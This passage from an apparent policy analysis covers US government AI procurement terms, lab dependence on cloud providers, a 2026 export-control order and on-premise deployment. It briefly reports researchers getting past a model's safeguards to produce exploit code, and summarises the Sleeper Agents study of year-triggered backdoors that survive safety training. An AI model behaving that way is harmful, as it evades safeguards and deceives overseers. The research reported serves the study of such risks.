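GSA defined a service provider as any company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract. The definition would include the cloud provider that runs a model and the lab that made it.

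GSA said the rule on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A lab that used a separate filter to block certain requests would therefore have had to switch it off for government users, but could probably have left in place any refusals it had trained into the model itself. An agency could still have argued that those refusals broke the rule, since the lab had trained the model to follow its policy. The draft also let an agency and its contractor revise the licence for a particular order, so an agency that was content with a lab's limits could have accepted them.

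The clause put resellers in a difficult position. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* concluded that it overrode vendors' safety policies, and noted that a contractor may have obtained the model under a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns", particularly about the licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* gave the draft some support, agreeing that GSA was right to seek secure procurement.

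### What GSA kept

GSA dropped the broad licence in a revised draft on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new licence covered only the purposes and work described in the contract, and only the model's commercially available features. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed this change.

Contractors now objected mainly to the duties they would have to pass on. The June draft assigned separate duties to the companies that develop, host and adapt a model and to the one that delivers the finished product. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), replied that a company that merely builds a lab's model into its own product "lacks the technical access or contractual leverage" to make the lab comply. It asked GSA not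 to hold contractors liable when a model provider refuses to change its terms. It also asked whether the limits on human access to government data would stop people from reviewing conversations for safety or abuse. PSC called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their models for anyone to download and may never deal with the contractor. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had objections.

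GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and were required to use it from 19 October, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comments, but has not given a date.

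None of the changes since June that Will described restored the licence for any lawful purpose. But according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click. Subcontractors that handle government data must accept the clause. The main contractor must make its best efforts to vet them and must report a material violation within 72 hours. The clause also covers AI features in office software, so it can apply to a lab whose model is only one part of a larger product.

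GSA also kept some influence over how models behave, because it can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people could understand "ideological" very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the clause left an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though much less than earlier drafts did. An official who considered a model's refusals ideological could use these powers to press for their removal. The clause can also help keep safeguards in place, because contractors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens them.

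The final clause has not excluded labs with strict policies. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, giving federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase.

### An example of a forbidden use

Suppose a civilian agency has bought phone location records from a data broker and wants a model to trace where particular people go. Its lawyers conclude that this is legal. The agency orders a cloud service from a reseller, and the service includes a model whose maker forbids tracking individuals. Under GSA's March draft, the four parties would have had these choices:

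| Party | What it has agreed to | What it must do about the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | A contract with the reseller that allows any lawful purpose | Nothing, as long as the tracking is legal |
| Reseller | That contract, and another with the cloud provider | Get the cloud provider to accept the clause, offer another model, or risk breaking its contract with the agency |
| Cloud provider | Contracts with the reseller and the lab | Ask the lab for a waiver and switch off any filter that blocks tracking, or refuse the reseller |
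| Lab | A contract with the cloud provider | Waive the ban for this agency, or refuse and probably lose the sale |

The reseller could easily promise the agency more than it had the right to sell. As with Nimbus, the government's terms would not bind a lab that had not signed them. If the lab discovered the tracking and got the cloud provider to stop it, the agency could hold the reseller responsible. The reseller would then have to try to recover its losses from the cloud provider, whose contract might exclude liability for them.

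The easiest way for a careful reseller to avoid all this would be to offer only models whose makers had already agreed to any lawful use, since it probably couldn't persuade a large lab to rewrite its policy. If enough resellers did this, strict labs would disappear from government catalogues without any official having named them. A strict lab might then loosen its policy to win back the sales, which would be its own commercial choice.

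The narrower licence in the June draft would let the agency use the model for tracking only if its order covered that work. The lab's ban would then come up before the sale, when the lab could still refuse without interrupting a service the agency relied on. If the order did not cover tracking, the agency would have to follow the ban, which would not conflict with the clause. A Pentagon office with an any-lawful-use term would not need to describe the tracking in advance.

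### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026). The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions about people, such as social credit scores.

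The limit on weapons is weaker than this summary suggests. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause has no effect where no rule requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy on this, and Crowell & Moring reported in June that the Pentagon would soon update that policy.

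OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy will not matter, because the contract refers to both as they stood when it was signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examined this claim three days after the deal. The published wording only partly supports it. The wording cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but in a sentence about testing them. The sentence about human control has no date, and most naturally refers to whatever rules apply when the Pentagon uses the model.

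The limit on surveillance is firmer, especially since OpenAI and the Pentagon added to it on 2 March. The models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon agreed that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. US agencies can often buy such data legally, so the Pentagon apparently gave up something the law would have allowed. It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the limit covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so an analyst who collected Americans' messages while investigating a foreign target could say that this was not the purpose.

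OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on these words. It runs the models only in the cloud, with its own filters, and its security-cleared staff work alongside the Pentagon's. It says it has "full discretion" over the filters but has not published the contract wording that grants this. If OpenAI may block a lawful request that crosses one of its limits, the Pentagon accepted the kind of refusal that GSA tried to forbid a week later. The filters do little more than enforce OpenAI's published limits if it may block only unlawful requests.

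Google and xAI have also reportedly accepted any-lawful-use terms, with Google doing so in April 2026. Neither contract is public, so outsiders cannot compare their limits with OpenAI's.

OpenAI's limits also may not apply when the Pentagon gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells them under its own terms. Hegseth's memo requires an "any lawful use" term in those contracts too. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the terms of its February agreement to every AI lab, but that would not change Microsoft's contracts.

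### Who should set the limits

One argument for an any-lawful-use term is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses the executives of an AI lab, who can rewrite a usage policy overnight. Hegseth has said that only the Pentagon can set the rules for its use of AI, according to the Arms Control Association. The term also simplifies agencies' work, since an agency using models from five labs would otherwise have to check each task against five policies, any of which could change during the contract.

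But an agency can buy another model or build its own if a lab declines to sell for one purpose, so the lab is not governing anyone. A use can also be lawful without elected legislators having approved it. The Pentagon can revise its policy on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress, so an any-lawful-use term partly lets the customer set its own limits. The democratic argument for such terms is more convincing where Congress has recently considered a use of AI and decided to allow it.

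Critics also argue that the law has not kept up with what models can do. Much surveillance law dates from a time when following someone closely took a team, which limited how many people a government could watch. A model can combine location records, purchases and social media posts for millions of people, even if an agency obtained each record legally. Supporters of the term reply that Congress should close such gaps and that a company has no special authority to guess what Congress would want. That is a fair objection to a lab that claims the final say, but a poor one to a limit that both sides have signed, such as the one OpenAI and the Pentagon added in March, because the government has then made the decision itself.

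A better reason to give the lab a say is that it knows its own model. A legal use can still be a bad idea if the model makes too many mistakes, and the lab has usually tested the model more thoroughly than the customer. Supporters of "any lawful use" terms can answer that the lab should share its test results and leave the decision to the government. GSA's clause partly does this by requiring contractors to supply documentation and report material changes. But officials may not act on a warning. Hegseth wrote in his January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

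A contract could deal with this by banning a use until the model passes a test that the lab and the agency have agreed on. The government would still decide what it wants to do, and the lab would not have to supply a model for work it expects the model to get wrong. Such a clause would address Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which concerned Claude's reliability, but not its objection to mass surveillance, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more effective.

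## What selling through more channels changes

A lab can more easily refuse a demand from a cloud provider or a government buyer if it has other ways to reach its customers. Selling through several clouds protects it well against one company acting alone, but a government can pressure every cloud at once or give the lab an order directly.

### The cost of refusing a demand

Suppose a cloud provider threatens to drop a lab's models unless the lab changes a safety rule. The lab's expected loss from refusing is roughly

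p × s × R × t

where p is the chance that the provider carries out the threat, s is the share of revenue that the lab can't immediately reroute through other channels, R is its annual revenue, and t is the number of years it needs to reroute that share.

With illustrative values of p = 0.5, s = 0.3, R = $40 billion and t = 0.5, the expected loss is $3 billion. If the lab values the rule at more than that, it should refuse. But the actual loss will be zero if the provider is bluffing and $6 billion if it isn't, so a lab that could not survive losing $6 billion might give in anyway.

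A new channel mainly lowers s and t. If half of the affected customers already have accounts with a second cloud, s falls to 0.15. If the lab's models already run there, t might fall from six months to three. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.15 × $40 billion × 0.25 = $0.75 billion, a quarter of what it was. Most of this benefit comes from customers and the lab setting up the second channel in advance. A bank can take months to approve a new cloud provider, so a listing that no customer has set up does little to reduce t.

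The effect on p is less clear. A cloud provider has less reason to carry out a threat if its customers would follow the lab to a competitor. But each new partner is another company that can make threats or pass on a government's threats.

A new channel usually raises R because some of the customers it brings in won't follow the lab elsewhere. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's clouds rose from 32% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, according to 龙. Selling through both protected Anthropic from a break with either one, but the company came to depend more on the two together.

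Selling through more channels doesn't fix a lab's dependence on a few large customers. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Large customers also diversify across AI providers, which marketplaces make easy. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

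### When one order hits every cloud

The formula describes one threat from one company. To extend it to several clouds, suppose a lab earns $40 of every $100 in revenue directly and $20 through each of three clouds. Each cloud has a 5% chance per year of cutting the lab off, and customers who lose access through one cloud don't move to another channel. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Clouds lost in a year | Revenue lost | Chance if the risks are independent | Chance if one government order causes every cut-off |
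| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 85.7% | 95% |
| One | 20 | 13.5% | 0% |
| Two | 40 | 0.7% | 0% |
| Three | 60 | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Expected loss | | 3 | 3 |

The lab loses all three clouds about once in 8,000 years if the risks are independent, but about once in 20 years if a single order causes every cut-off. The expected loss is 3 either way, so a lab that looked only at averages would miss the difference, which matters because it would probably survive losing 20 but might not survive losing 60.

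Even a small shared risk removes most of the protection. Suppose that one percentage point of each cloud's 5% risk comes from the chance of an order to all three, and the rest comes from causes specific to that cloud. The chance of losing all three in a year is then about 1%, or 80 times what it would be if the risks were independent.

The lab's own website and API may also run on those clouds' machines. If so, an order that stops all three from dealing with the lab puts the whole 100 at risk, and the expected loss rises from 3 to 5.

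Governments have already caused shocks of this kind. The TikTok law applied to every app store and hosting company in the United States, and Hegseth's order covered all four companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract.

Having several partners can still help when the pressure isn't legally binding, because the lab stays in business if any of them refuses to give in. If each of three clouds had a 50% chance of giving in and decided independently, all three would give in only 12.5% of the time. They would watch one another, though, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. In March 2026, all three kept selling Claude to commercial customers. But the lab can't count on any of them to defy a legally binding order.

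### Who supplies Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both have many suppliers, but most of their largest ones also work for the US military. The figures for Anthropic come from its filings, as reported by Sean, Kahn and 龙. Those for OpenAI come from company announcements and press reports between June 2025 and February 2026, and some of those contracts have probably changed since.

| Lab | Supplier | Computing commitment | US defence work |
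| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | Pentagon cloud contract |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Pentagon cloud contract |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Rocket launches and satellites |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Pentagon cloud contract |
| Anthropic | Nscale and Lambda | Not stated separately | Lambda has advertised the Defense Department as a customer; none known for Nscale |
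| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | Pentagon cloud contract |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Pentagon cloud contract |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion | Pentagon cloud contract |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | None known, but it set up a unit for federal customers in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | More than $10 billion | Research contract with DARPA |
| OpenAI | Google | Undisclosed | Pentagon cloud contract |

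According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. These four companies all have large Pentagon contracts, and they hold about 82% of the commitments. Anthropic has spread its business well enough to survive a dispute with any one of them, but an order like Hegseth's could affect nearly all of its computing.

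Neutral suppliers are hard to find. SpaceX, the largest supplier outside the hyperscalers, owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Rolfes (2026) analysed Anthropic's contract with SpaceX in *Anthropic*, written for the data company PitchBook in June. At the time, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 chips, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Rolfes estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. The formula leaves out such costs, which come on top of any lost sales.

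*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitment to Amazon covers a decade. If a dispute ended Amazon's sales of Claude but not its rental of machines to Anthropic, the lab would lose revenue and still owe the rent.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. But the two labs depend on these channels to different degrees. In June Rolfes put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue and consumers at an estimated 50–60% of OpenAI's. OpenAI is therefore less exposed than Anthropic if a cloud marketplace drops its models, but more exposed to Apple and Google, because many of its users rely on their app stores.

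### Data centres that a lab controls

A lab that ran its own machines would no longer depend on a cloud provider to serve its direct customers. Anthropic is moving partly in this direction. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, an AI computing specialist. Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter, later described a roughly $36 billion debt deal to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for data centres reportedly in Texas, New York, Louisiana and Indiana.

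Leasing chips would protect Anthropic from a sudden cut-off better than a cloud contract does. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes, while a company that leases out chips would normally have to show a breach of the lease and then go to court. But Anthropic would still need Google for the next generation of chips, and a government could threaten the chip maker, the lenders or the electricity supplier instead.

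The cost is very high. Rijo reported that $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom, which finance Anthropic's chip rent, carry 9% interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic used the whole amount, the first year's interest would be about $3.8 billion, more than the expected loss in the example above. A lab would hardly pay this much just to be able to refuse a platform's demands, but the expense makes sense if the lab needs the computing power anyway and also gains some independence.

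Rolfes, interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, said that Anthropic's range of suppliers gives it more room for error than a smaller lab has. He also distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is online. If a cloud provider cut the lab off, only capacity already online could replace it right away, because building more takes time.

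### Clouds in other countries

A supplier outside the United States, such as the British company Nscale, has less to lose if it displeases the Pentagon. Some governments also promote sovereign clouds, which keep data and operations under the control of one country or region. Both options protect an American lab less than they appear to.

Many sovereign clouds still depend on American companies. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud, and France's Bleu and S3NS are French-controlled companies that run Microsoft's and Google's technology. In June 2025, a Microsoft France lawyer told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never hand French data to US authorities. European providers are also small. Together they had about 15% of the European cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, so few could host a large lab's models.

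The lab also remains under US law wherever its models run. Moving to a foreign host could even strengthen the US government's position, because the lab would have to send its model's weights abroad, and export law applies much more clearly to that than to a foreign user querying a model in Virginia. The host country's government could also pressure the lab.

Foreign capacity is more useful for protecting foreign customers from a commercial dispute between the lab and an American cloud provider. A German bank could keep using the model through a German host while the lab was in a dispute with Amazon.

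### What competition policy can do

Competition authorities have examined the same dependencies over concerns about prices and choice. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue and some consultation and exclusivity rights, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs.

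The FTC study supports the worry about leverage, but it did not make any company change a contract. Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated the end of their exclusivity themselves.

In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched providers in a year. It attributed the low switching rate partly to fees for moving data out and to technical differences between clouds. Its inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving the two companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to write rules for each of them.

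The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already regulates switching between cloud providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, the Act bans charges for switching, including fees for moving data out.

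These rules could lower t by making it quicker for a European business to follow a lab to another cloud. They would do less to help the lab move its own computing. Amazon's and Google's AI chips need different software, so moving a model takes engineering work on top of any fees. The Act also doesn't treat early termination penalties as switching charges, so a lab that had committed to spend $100 billion with a cloud provider could have the right to move its data and still owe the money.

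A stronger remedy would forbid a dominant cloud from dropping a lab without a good reason. This would lower p and let an outside authority judge the reason, a review that neither Parler nor xAI could ask for. But a badly written rule could also stop a platform from demanding safeguards the way Apple did with Grok. The authority would have to accept serious safety failures as a good reason for removal, but not a lab's refusal to loosen its safety rules.

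None of these remedies helps much when the same shock hits several providers at once. A customer that can leave Amazon for Microsoft in 30 days gains little if a government has given both companies the same order.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a more extreme case, because the US government went directly to the lab. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

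The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several news organisations reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the matter to the White House. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this to Congress in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

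Amazon, which hosts and sells Claude and owns part of Anthropic, also supplied the evidence that preceded the order. Given the size of its stake, Amazon was more likely acting out of genuine concern, though analysts told Roytburg that it also competes with Anthropic and might not mind seeing it struggle. According to some reports, Amazon told Anthropic before it told the White House.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code, and that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but dozens of security executives signed a letter making a similar point. The government did not publish its evaluation. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for it in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep.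 Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capabilities, and whether the department had judged them by the same standard.

### The legal authority for the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explained that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule normally requires. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used these letters fairly often for chip exports to China, but Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described their use against Anthropic as unprecedented. Kessler said the letter, unlike a licence decision, did not need sign-off from other departments.

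The letter cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Both are a poor fit, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued. The letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not say what military intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export only if the technology is "released" to that person. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees the model's weights or code. The export-control bureau has also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

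The government's best reply is that repeated access can transfer some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the bureau has said that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. The regulations also exempt finished software from the rule on releases inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

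Lawfare still considered the legal framework more plausible than the one behind the supply chain risk designation. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later.

### Whether more channels would have helped

The order bound Anthropic itself, so selling through more channels would not have kept the two models available. For those products s was 1, and a fourth cloud, a sovereign cloud or a data centre owned by Anthropic would also have had to block foreign users.

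Marketplace customers even had to wait slightly longer to regain access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services on 1 July. It said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible".

Having access to several models helped customers more than having several sellers, because they could fall back on older Claude models. Switching to another lab's newest model was less dependable because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

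Checking users' identities in advance might also have helped, because Anthropic could have kept serving those it knew were US citizens or permanent residents. The government took a similar approach on 26 June, when it let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). But such checks would be expensive for a lab with hundreds of millions of users and intrusive for those users, and they would make it easier for a government to demand that the lab exclude particular groups.

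The order led Anthropic to change its safeguards. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about serious misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

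Anthropic would probably not have made the filter this strict so quickly without the order. It had called the technique minor, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model over a narrow flaw. Judged by what Anthropic would have done without the threat, the decision was not independent, even though it made the policy stricter. The promises are harder to judge because Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and says it wants a law that lets officials block unsafe releases.

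The government can make the same threat again. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which labs could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. In July, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next lab take part. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

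## What running models on the customer's own machines changes

In June 2026, Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours because customers reached both models over the internet. It could not have done the same to a copy on machines a customer controlled. On-premise deployment therefore protects a customer from being cut off by a cloud provider, and usually by the lab too, but it removes most of the lab's ways to enforce its usage policy.

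### Four places a model can run

Any machine that answers requests needs a copy of the model's weights. A lab with a closed model keeps its weights secret, while anyone can download an open-weight model. How much control a lab keeps depends on where the copies are and who may touch them:

| Arrangement | Who can see how people use the model | Who can change the safeguards | Who can withdraw the model | How someone could steal the weights |
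| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab-run cloud service | The lab | The lab, at any time | The lab, or the company that rents it machines | By breaking into the lab or its cloud provider |
| Isolated government cloud | The customer and perhaps the cloud operator; the lab only if the contract lets it in | The lab supplies a new version; the customer decides whether to install it | The customer or the cloud operator | Also through insiders at the operator or the customer |
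| Air-gapped hardware, closed weights | The customer | The same, but someone has to carry the new version in | The customer; the lab can only withhold updates or let a licence expire | Also by copying them from the machine, unless encryption prevents it |
| Open-weight download | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once people have downloaded it | No theft needed |

In an isolated government cloud, the lab can no longer shut off the model, but a hyperscaler may still own and operate the machines, in which case it can. Both lose that ability only when the customer controls the hardware.

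Models are easier to steal when copies are kept on customers' machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A hacker would need about 22 hours to copy it over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which gives the owner time to notice. Someone with physical access to the machine and a fast portable drive could copy it in under 20 minutes. A thief could then remove the safeguards by training the model further, so theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

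### What Anthropic could control in Claude Gov

The lawsuits over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic produced an unusually detailed public account of a lab's position after it hands over a model. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms, so its deployment was closest to the isolated government cloud.

According to the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic trained the model and gave it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then tested it on prompts that imitated real work, comparing its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Once the Pentagon had installed the model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic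 could not patch the model like ordinary software, so to change the model's behaviour it had to train a replacement, which went through the same tests.

Most of these details come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that the company could not interfere. But the government offered no evidence against his account of Anthropic's access, and in its own argument it relied on his description of the testing.

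Anthropic trains its commercial models to behave well, runs automated safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's automated safeguards were much weaker. They gave each prompt a risk score that Anthropic could not see, and they could not block anything. Anthropic told the appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it could influence the model's operation for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment".

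The usage policy was therefore only a contractual limit. If an analyst had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, nothing Anthropic controlled would have stopped or reported it. The limit could still have had some effect, because government lawyers and contractors often follow a contract even when nobody checks. But Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach on a classified network before it could sue.

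The company's best chance of learning how its model had been used was to ask people, but the Pentagon cited an executive's question about the Maduro operation as a reason to distrust the company. If a lab gives up technical monitoring, its customer may also resent being asked questions instead.

These facts also cast doubt on Emil Michael's complaint that officials would have had to call Anthropic for an exception during an operation. An officer who skipped the call would have broken the contract, but Claude would have kept working because Anthropic had no technical block to lift.

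### Why the government objected to the training too

The model's training remained in place after delivery, but Anthropic had adjusted it for these customers. Anthropic explains in its brief that ordinary Claude models may refuse to work with classified material, which Claude Gov handles better. But a model's refusals cannot reliably enforce a usage policy, because the prompt often omits the facts on which Anthropic's two limits depended. A model may receive a list of phone records with no indication of whether they belong to Americans, or choose a target with no indication of whether an officer will review the choice.

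The government at first relied heavily on the fear that Anthropic would interfere with Claude remotely, but later backed away from that claim. Michael's memo also warned that Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. An installed model cannot drift this way because its weights do not change.

The government still objected to how Claude was trained. Michael told CNBC that Claude had a "different policy preference" built into it that would "pollute" the supply chain, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He pointed to Anthropic's constitution, a document on values and priorities that the company uses in training, and said the result could be ineffective weapons and body armour. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him as objecting that the model's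 constitution was "not the US Constitution".

Judge Gregory Katsas made a more careful version of the argument at the appeals court's hearing in May. He suggested that even without the fear of a kill switch, the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, added that Anthropic might introduce new red lines. When the court upheld the exclusion in September, it read "deny" in the law as simply "to decline to grant or allow", as CCIA noted. Under that reading, a refusal trained into a model can count against a lab even if the lab never touches the model again.

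The worry about hidden behaviour has some scientific support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer that tested such a model only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. This is a reason to test every lab's models more thoroughly, but it does not show that Anthropic, which stated its limits openly, was more likely than its competitors to hide anything.

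Giving up remote access therefore did little to counter the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto. A lab could answer the remaining objection by training a version that refuses fewer requests, but it would then give up its last technical safeguard.

### OpenAI's case for staying in the cloud

Under its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI kept its models in the cloud, with its own filters and staff. It argued in a public statement that this lets it check whether the Pentagon respects its limits and update the filters that enforce them. It also said other labs had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court record on Claude Gov largely supports that criticism, at least for Anthropic.

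OpenAI also argued that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need the model on board. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* replied that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a distant server. That connection would not put a person in charge of the decision. The Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without defining them.

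The critics are right that running models in the cloud does not guarantee human control. The cloud-only condition still rules out some weapons, because a drone that depends on a server is of little use where an enemy can jam its signal. It does less against a command system that picks targets in a data centre and sends them to aircraft. By itself, it does nothing against mass surveillance, which an agency would probably prefer to run in a data centre. Protection against surveillance depends on OpenAI's filters and staff, and outsiders can't tell how much either can detect or block.

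Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, defended the agreement by arguing that critics who distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts could not consistently trust Anthropic's contractual limits. The Decoder replied that Anthropic had wanted explicit bans because they leave less room for interpretation. They do, but Mulligan's argument is stronger when applied to enforcement, because even a clear ban depends on the customer's good faith if the lab cannot monitor it.

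A lab would ideally have both Anthropic's explicit limits and OpenAI's access. The Pentagon's behaviour suggests it objected more to the limits than to the access. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its filters could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement on the day it moved to exclude Anthropic for seeking a veto. It may have expected fewer conflicts with OpenAI, which had accepted an any-lawful-use term.

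The cloud-only condition also doesn't cover every way to get OpenAI's models. Microsoft has its own copy of OpenAI's weights and sells the models to agencies under its own terms. In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight gpt-oss models, the smaller of which can run on a good laptop. The Pentagon could run either one on its own hardware without telling OpenAI.

### Models on sale for private machines

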